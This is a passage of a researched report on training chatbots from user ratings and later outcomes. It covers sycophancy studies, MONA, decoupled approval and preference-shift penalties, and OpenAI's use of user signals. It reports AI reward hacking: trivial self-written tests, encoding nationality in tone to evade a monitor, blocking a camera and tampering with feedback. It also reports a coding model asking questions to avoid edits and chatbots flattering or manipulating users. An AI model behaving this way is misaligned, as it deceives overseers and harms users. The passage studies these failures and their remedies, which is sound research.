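Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor could not penalise code that Composer had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. A chatbot penalised whenever its advice turned out badly might similarly learn to give advice too vague to act on.

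Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide in live training than in a simulated environment, because real users with work to do will object. This is convincing for a broken tool call, which leaves the user without the code they wanted, but less so for sycophancy. A programmer who insists on a poor database design will probably keep code that implements it, and that code will count as a success. Keeping code is a slower and more considered form of approval than clicking a button, but it still depends on what the user believes.

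### Ratings after people have acted

Conversations about relationships, health or money leave fewer traces than code. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A stronger model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks:

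- *Reality distortion*, where Claude could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- *Value judgement distortion*, where the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write to an estranged relative.

More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Another model summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

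Anthropic estimates that severe risk occurs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe risk appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Sycophantic validation was the most common source of reality distortion, ahead of outright fabrication. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and rarely pushed back.

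The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had occurred. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018% (about 270). These are probably underestimates, because many people never return to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out. A developer would have very few such reports to train on.

In the study's separate sample of rated conversations, thumbs-up rates were above average for risky conversations but well below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements. Some of this reversal comes from how the researchers identified the cases, because they looked for signs such as expressions of regret, and someone who writes "I should have listened to my intuition" is likely to click thumbs-down. The study is good evidence that people mark advice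 down once they recognise its harm. But it compared different conversations and didn't track how one person's rating changed, so it can't show how often a rating would change if a company asked again later.

Ratings did not fall where users had adopted false beliefs. Detecting those failures would require a record that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as money lost, and chatbot companies seldom have one.

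### Trials that follow people after the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship question with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed participants again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

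Of the people who discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed it. But the well-being of the personal-question group improved no more than the hobby group's. It was slightly lower right after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the second survey.

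The trial illustrates how a later survey could mislead a developer. People who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make a change may be more likely to follow advice and to feel better afterwards. A company that rewarded each answer that preceded a good survey response would be rewarding the chatbot for its users' motivation.

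Rewarding a chatbot when people follow its advice could also encourage flattery. The trial found no clear link between an overall sycophancy score and following the advice. But in an exploratory analysis of separate kinds of sycophancy, participants whose conversations contained more flattery were more likely to have followed the advice. This analysis can't establish that flattery persuaded them.

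Random assignment avoids the problem of motivation. Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of the chatbot access to participants' personal details. People randomly assigned to those versions followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% versus 73.6%) and later reported slightly higher well-being. A developer can learn from this comparison which version did better, but not which answers to reward.

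The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and tested one short conversation with extra safeguards, including a filter that replaced replies it judged harmful before participants saw them. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens after people get bad advice.

The choice of survey question matters too. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment that tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Talking to a chatbot made people feel better about the conversation but may have left them lonelier. A survey only about the conversation would have missed the possible effect on loneliness.

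Repeated use can also change survey answers. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about the user. A company comparing survey scores from one month to the next could therefore mistake the effects of repeated use for improvements in the model. The daily surveys measured attitudes and reliance, but not whether the advice improved anyone's relationships.

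### What outcome signals cost

The first drawback is delay. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, it would release 67 to 100 versions in the two to three weeks that Luettgau and colleagues waited, so a reward based on their survey would apply to a model that users no longer had. Even Composer's feedback, which now arrives within an hour, will slow down as the model takes on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect the slower feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

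Missing data can make bad answers look good. Suppose a support chatbot gives 100 customers the wrong answer, and 30 come back to complain while 70 give up. If the company treats silence as success, it records a 70% success rate. A more persuasive wrong answer might cut the complaints to 10 and raise the recorded rate to 90%. Luettgau and colleagues could avoid most of this problem because they recruited study participants and contacted them again, but a company can't make its users answer a survey.

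Better records of what happened after a conversation usually require more surveillance. Cursor can see what happens to its suggestions because people work in its editor. A company that wanted to know whether its chatbot's financial or medical advice had worked would need to link conversations to people's bank accounts or health records. Even linking one person's chats with each other raises privacy concerns, which is why Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately.

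Much personal advice also has no measurable outcome. If a user ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed friends. The user may feel both relief and regret, and neither shows whether the advice was good.

### Why later rewards can encourage manipulation

Suppose a company rewards a health chatbot for users' satisfaction after three months. The chatbot can earn the reward by giving good advice, but also by discouraging users from seeing a doctor who might contradict it, or by lowering their expectations so that a poor result seems acceptable. The world model in the simulated shopping tests had no access to the conversation, but a real user has been talking to the chatbot all along, which can influence their survey answers.

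This possibility comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit over several steps. Ordinary training favours the action that leads to the highest total

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. An early action can earn credit by making later rewards easier to get, even if it does so by weakening the later check.

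Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's approval of the step. The overseer, who can be a person or a model, predicts how useful the step will be later, but does not see what happens next. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

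### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how they assigned credit.

In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same expected result. For example, if every test for a prime-number checker used a prime, a program that always answered "yes" would pass. The model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

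In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then rejecting the English one. The monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

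The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Agents trained to consider many future steps learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers then added errors to the overseer's approval. With these errors, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but even when the errors were large, some settings produced good results without cheating.

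Farquhar and colleagues also repeated the loan task with a result in place of the overseer's prediction. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the summary earned whatever reward that decision received. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Looking only one step ahead didn't prevent this once the approval itself depended on the outcome.

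### The dispute over long horizons

Farquhar and colleagues discuss the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, and argue that judging steps in advance would be safer for future models with superhuman abilities. But Liang and colleagues' experiments support judging in hindsight to reduce people-pleasing, since training on judgements made before the outcome taught their chatbot to create false hopes.

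The two methods address different failures. A flattering answer can earn a high rating in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot prevent this. An overseer who likes flattery will approve the answer. MONA addresses plans in which one step sets up a reward at a later step, such as gradually teaching a user to distrust other sources and then receiving a good review. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with methods that improve how each step is judged.

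The choice also depends on how easily the chatbot can influence the outcome measure. A user's satisfaction after months of conversation is much easier to influence than a television's resolution. The outcome should also be worth pursuing. In the loan experiment, the reward favoured discrimination, and training on the fixed copy's decisions taught the model to discriminate.

MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but proved brilliant. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025 and advised more monitoring instead. They also acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive from training. A model that already had manipulative habits could keep them.

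The MONA paper includes no test on a chatbot trained on user ratings. The method might discourage a chatbot from steering users away from booking, as chatbots did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, because the steering reply would no longer earn credit for the good rating at the end. But a steering reply that suggested other dates would still earn approval if the overseer thought the suggestion was helpful.

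A developer could also use outcomes to compare finished models instead of training on them directly, as GitHub has done with retained characters. Choosing between a few versions puts much less pressure on a model than training it on millions of individual outcomes, so the model has less opportunity to learn how to influence the measure. The pressure can still build up if a company selects by the same measure at every release.

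## Penalising changes in the user's preferences

Hindsight ratings and outcome signals work best when the user's wishes stay the same while the chatbot tries to meet them. But a chatbot can also earn better ratings by changing those wishes, which is called *induced preference shift*.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is genuinely satisfied. A hindsight rating wouldn't catch this, because by then Alice no longer wants what she first asked for.

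Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos in a feed, raised this concern before chatbots did. *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) summarises a field experiment published in *Nature*, in which researchers paid X users in 2023 to use either a chronological or an algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative, for example on the war in Ukraine. The experiment shows that one feed can both increase engagement and change opinions, but not that engagement rose because opinions changed.

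Chatbots can change preferences too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal topics, and 43% of their conversations were mainly emotional support. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Emotional support shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen it. The trial did not test whether training on ratings makes this effect larger.

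### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict such shifts and train against them. They designed it for recommenders, and it has four steps:

1. The developer trains a model on past records of what the system offered each user and what the user picked. The model must explain each pick through an estimate of the user's preferences at that moment, so it learns how preferences move.
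2. The developer simulates the same users with a new recommender. The model estimates a user's preferences, simulates a pick, adds it to the user's history and repeats.
3. The developer works out a baseline, which the researchers call "safe shifts". They used two. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is how preferences would move under a recommender that shows items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.
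4. Training penalises the new recommender for moving users away from these baselines.

Let $\hat{r}_t(u)$ be the engagement that the item chosen at step $t$ would earn from a user with preferences $u$. The distance from a baseline is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat{r}_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

where $u_t^{\pi}$ are the preferences the user develops under the new recommender $\pi$ and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the baseline preferences. The distance is large when the items please only the person the recommender has created. Subtracting a share of both distances from engagement gives, after rescaling, the training objective

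$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[C_t + \nu_1 I_t + \nu_2 R_t\right]$$

Here $C_t$ is the user's engagement with the chosen item after the recommender has changed their preferences, $I_t$ is the item's score under the user's initial preferences, and $R_t$ is its score under the preferences the user would have with the random recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a feed of conspiracy videos scores 8 by the user's changed preferences, −4 by the user's initial preferences and −2 by the random baseline. A gardening feed scores 5, 5 and 4 on the same measures. The conspiracy feed wins 8 to 5 on engagement alone, but the gardening feed wins 14 to 2 if all three terms have equal weight.

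### What the penalty did to simulated users

The researchers needed to know users' true preferences to check the method, so they tested it on simulated people. Each person's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. People with certain tastes chose more predictably, which let a recommender earn more engagement. People's tastes also shifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy, following a rule adapted from an economic model.

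The researchers trained recommenders either to maximise the next step's reward or, through reinforcement learning, to maximise reward over many steps. These are the scores with the true simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Many steps, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
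| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Many steps, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pushed users' tastes into one narrow region. It earned the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines and reduced engagement by about 30%.

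The penalised recommenders were trained on the total, so their higher total was expected. A harder test was to train on the learned model of users instead of the true users, as a company would have to. The penalised recommender then scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as high as before. But for the recommender trained without a penalty, the learned model's estimate was 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. A company relying on the model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how harmful the unpenalised one was.

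Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complex ways. The method also needs a rule that links preferences to choices. Such a rule is plausible when someone picks from a list of videos, but a chatbot user usually gets a single answer.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. The 2024 paper extends it from recommenders to AI systems in general, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends it from one user to a population. Carroll also worked with Williams and colleagues on the simulated-chat experiments, which tested other remedies but not this penalty.

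### Which version of the person should judge

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change. A standard reinforcement learning model has one fixed reward function. In the researchers' model, the reward depends on the person's *cognitive state* (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system has three steps.

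| Whose preferences count | Conspiracies three times | Nothing three times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show conspiracies |

Feeds that count clicks as they happen resemble judging moment by moment. The researchers liken ordinary training on human preferences to judging at the end, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. They think this is likely to lead to sycophancy. By the same reasoning, a hindsight rating comes from a person whose preferences have had even longer to change.

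Judging a chatbot's influence by the user's initial preferences can lock people into those preferences. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, his initial preferences would favour keeping him one. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question. This approach can even reward change that makes a person miserable. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

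The researchers compare five other notions of alignment:

| Notion | What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | High scores by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | High scores at each moment, without altering how preferences would have moved | Often allows only inaction |
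| Myopic | A high score for the next step alone | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged | High scores by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first conspiracy loses 100 points and the gains come later. It would still show clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust afterwards. That was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But longer horizons bring back the incentive to change Bob. For a simple class of settings with two possible sets of preferences, the researchers prove that if the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged one, a system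 that looks far enough ahead will do best by changing them.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows influence only where all the person's possible selves agree that it is better than doing nothing. Bob's two selves disagree, so the system must not influence him. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a rule would often recommend inaction in practice. They would accept influence within limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences, how much conflict it may create between short-term wants and deeper values, and how much the person may regret the result. They offer a mathematical sketch and no experiment. The limit on regret would not protect Bob, who ends up content, so his protection would depend on the other two limits, and someone would need to decide how strict to make them.

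### Scoring answers as if the user had not changed

A developer can remove the reward for changing people without penalising change itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something like a user's preferences *delicate* when it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate. Ordinary training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(a, z^{\pi})]$, where $a$ is the system's action and $z^{\pi}$ are the preferences that the system $\pi$ produces. Their method maximises

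$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(a, \bar{z})\right]$$

where $\bar{z}$ are the preferences the user would have had under a default the developer trusts. The action can still earn reward by being useful, but not by making the user easier to please. This closely resembles the baseline terms in the 2022 penalty. The difference is that the penalty also keeps some reward for pleasing the changed user.

Their simplest example has an agent that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. With the new objective, training scores the short path as though the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. Alice's assistant would likewise gain nothing by soothing her worries, but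 if she changed her mind for other reasons, it could adapt.

The researchers also simulated a recommender serving ten types of user. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if its unintended effects on people are harmless, and the researchers know of no way to prove that in advance.

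Penalising preference changes also leaves ordinary sycophancy in place. A user who already believes that Mercury is the hottest planet may rate agreement highly under their original preferences. The chatbot gets that rating without changing the user, so a developer would still need something like an agreement penalty.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tested the method on deception in two simple games. In one, a war game, the researchers removed the agent's reward for influencing its opponent's decision, so the agent had no incentive to deceive.

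### Asking about an answer the chatbot did not give

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and so may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. The paper proposes *decoupled approval*, in which the system draws two actions independently from the same model, carries out one and asks the rater about the other. Training uses only that rating.

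Suppose a frank answer deserves 1 point and a flattering one 0. Receiving flattery puts the user in a generous mood, which adds 3 points to the next rating. If the chatbot flatters half the time, the average ratings are:

| How the rating works | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| User rates the answer they received | 1 | 3 |
| User rates a separate answer, and the mood lifts any rating | 2.5 | 1.5 |
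| User rates a separate answer, and the mood lifts only ratings of flattery | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second case, the generous mood benefits both answers equally, so it no longer favours flattery. Uesato and colleagues prove this in general. If the true approval of the queried answer $k$ is $\delta(k)$ and the system's influence adds an amount $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right]$$

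The term $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is the adjustment that makes answer $k$ more likely. These adjustments average to zero, so an influence that doesn't depend on $k$ cancels out.

The proof fails when an action specifically raises approval of itself, as in the last row of the table. The researchers call such actions "self-aggrandizing". Teaching a user to enjoy flattery is an example. They suspect that the method can still work if the system takes such actions rarely enough. In the example, the average bonus for flattery is three times the share of answers that flatter, so training favours flattery only if the chatbot already flatters more than a third of the time. A model that starts by flattering 20% of the time would learn to flatter less. This assumes that the mood passes after one rating, but a real change in preferences could last and build up.

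Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its feedback passes through movable blocks, so the agent can raise its score by pushing them. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. An agent trained one step at a time on approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, and decoupling cut this to 6%, the same rate as an agent that could not alter its feedback. Most of the improvement came from the one-step approval training, which Farquhar and colleagues later adapted in MONA.

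The researchers also tried ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

A computer program supplied the approval in these tests, and no simulated person's preferences changed. A real person rating an answer that the system did not give would have to imagine where it would have led. In a chat, the user would also have to read that answer, which may sway them. Having an independent rater read it instead would protect the user, though the answer could still sway the rater.

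### Good advice changes people too

Teachers, doctors and therapists are often useful because they change what people want. If Bob's example were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and he hated exercise at first and then came to love it, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would now want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right judge, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

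Penalising changes in users' opinions could even encourage sycophancy. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always supported them or presented a balanced view. Opinions changed for 59% of those with the disagreeing chatbot, 33% with the supportive one and 31% with the balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the difference between the disagreeing and supportive chatbots was not statistically significant. But if the pattern holds, the penalty would fall more heavily on the chatbot that challenged people than on the one that supported them.

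*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences can shift over time and argues that developers need to understand why before they respond. A later judgement may reflect more careful thought, or it may come from someone who has stopped considering all the information. A chatbot should follow the first kind of change and probably ignore the second, but both could look the same in the ratings.

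The baseline is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a feed. A feed can use random videos as its baseline, but random answers from a chatbot would be useless. A company could compare users with people who have no chatbot, but those people might ask a friend, search the web or ask nobody. It could use its previous model as the baseline, but then small shifts could accumulate. If each release were allowed to raise the share of users who prefer the chatbot to their friends by two percentage points, ten releases could raise it by twenty.

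### Learning preferences from people already influenced

The 2022 method learns how preferences change from the records of people who have already used a recommender. Simulating random recommendations does not remove that recommender's influence on them. In the experiment on X, switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no effect comparable to switching the other way. People had followed conservative activist accounts while using the algorithm and kept following them afterwards. A researcher who used their behaviour on the chronological feed to estimate their natural preferences would have included the algorithm's effect in the baseline.

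Collecting fresh ratings has the same weakness. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a new reward model trained on his latest ratings would learn that he likes conspiracy theories. Asking people directly helps only partly, because the wording of the question can affect their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although both describe the same odds.

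### No test on a chatbot yet

Nobody appears to have published a test of the preference-shift penalty on a chatbot or a live product as of 2026. The experiments on path-specific objectives and decoupled approval described here also took place in simulations and games.

A company could measure changes in users' preferences without first building a model of them. The ChatGPT trial assigned people at random and asked about their preferences before and after a month of use. The company could do the same with new customers and two versions of its chatbot, then compare how much each version changed people's preferences. This would avoid guessing preferences from clicks, but it would not show which changes were bad. If the new version led more people than the old one to prefer a chatbot over a friend for discussing their problems, the company would still have to decide whether it had helped them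 or made them dependent.

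## Why companies keep satisfaction ratings in training

Companies have a financial reason to keep user ratings in training. Ratings are the quickest sign of which version of a chatbot people will choose and return to, so a developer that gives them less influence can lose customers. A company would also make more money if people came to prefer its chatbot to their friends, because they would use it more.

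### From a good rating to revenue

The commercial case for training on ratings is that it helps a model win live comparisons, where users choose between two answers, and that people return more often to a model they prefer and bring in more money when they do.

OpenAI has made the last two claims itself. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness, and expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe "for the long haul". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company adds advertising and shopping to its sources of income and reports record numbers of daily and weekly users.

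The evidence is strongest for the first claim. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of OpenAI by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Unnamed people who worked on GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily on users' choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). Training on users' choices had produced a model that people preferred, with little sign that it was more capable.

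Some evidence, mostly from unnamed sources, supports the claim that people return to what they prefer. One person who worked on the model told the *Journal* that user feedback had brought a "wow" bump in daily users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports a similar result for the sycophantic update of April 2025. Four employees said that users in live tests preferred the update's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

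However, frequent use doesn't prove that a chatbot is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but either way heavy use was a poor sign that ChatGPT was helping.

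The claim about money has the least public evidence. OpenAI has not published how much extra revenue a more agreeable model brings, and serving free ChatGPT users takes computing power. But investors also value growth. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in late 2025 and had agreed to spend up to $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI might struggle to pay for these contracts if rivals kept taking its users.

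A live test also detects a gain in visits much more easily than an increase in a rare harm. Suppose a company gives two versions of its chatbot to 100,000 people each. If 50% of users return to the old version on a given day and 50.5% return to the new one, the counts are 50,000 and 50,500, a gap that chance would seldom produce. Suppose the new version also raises the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT in 2025, to 0.08%. The counts are then 70 and 80, a gap that could easily be chance, but among 800 million users the same increase would mean 80,000 more people showing these signs.

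### How people rated a chatbot that took their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the best public experiments on users' demand for agreeable chatbots, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first compared 11 models with people on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of disputes in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

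The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, such as a conflict with relatives or over housework. Half read a reply from GPT-4o that took their side, and the other half read a reply in the same style that told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

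| Measure in the live conversation | Effect of a chatbot that took the user's side |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 8% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 10% lower |

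The results in the imagined disputes were similar, with quality ratings 9% to 15% higher for sycophantic replies. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. A company that chose between the two chatbots by end-of-conversation ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, which left people less willing to make amends.

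Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair, so many probably did not see its agreement as flattery. In one experiment, participants rated the same reply lower when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

These figures probably overstate what a company would lose by making its chatbot frank. The experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that condemned the user, and had no neutral version. The 13% is also based on how likely participants said they were to use the model for similar questions in future (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint). There is no record of whether they came back, and many people who give a higher answer will never return. Still, Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied even with a chatbot instructed to be accurate and respectful, so making the criticism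 more tactful would probably not remove the whole difference.

Users also differ more in what they want than an average suggests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the main Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many posters found the praise irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the reassurance. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample can't show how common each view is among ordinary users.

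### What is known about OpenAI's use of user signals

The *Journal* reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day. Unnamed people involved in the training said the company called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. OpenAI has not published a description of it. The method learns from these choices, so giving thumbs ratings less weight would not affect it.

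Unnamed people who worked on GPT-4o said that some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. They said engineers kept using them for later updates because the model was so popular.

By then, returning users had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said the move was controversial because researchers had previously cared more about impressive demonstrations than about how many people used a product.

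OpenAI told the *Journal* that after the April 2025 update it adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety systems. GPT-5, released that August, scored much lower for sycophancy in OpenAI's tests.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. Turley wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

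On 1 December, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through people familiar with it. The *Journal* quoted the memo, in which Altman made improving the model through "better use of user signals" the top priority. His example of success was the top place on LM Arena.

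The memo is good evidence of what Altman wanted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI later gave users' ratings more weight. Better use of the ratings could include filtering out flattery. In the memo, Altman also asked for more personalisation, which may carry its own risk, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user profiles suggest.

Other developers have published standards for behaviour more readily than details of training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection, but it doesn't give the weight of users' ratings in training.

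### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

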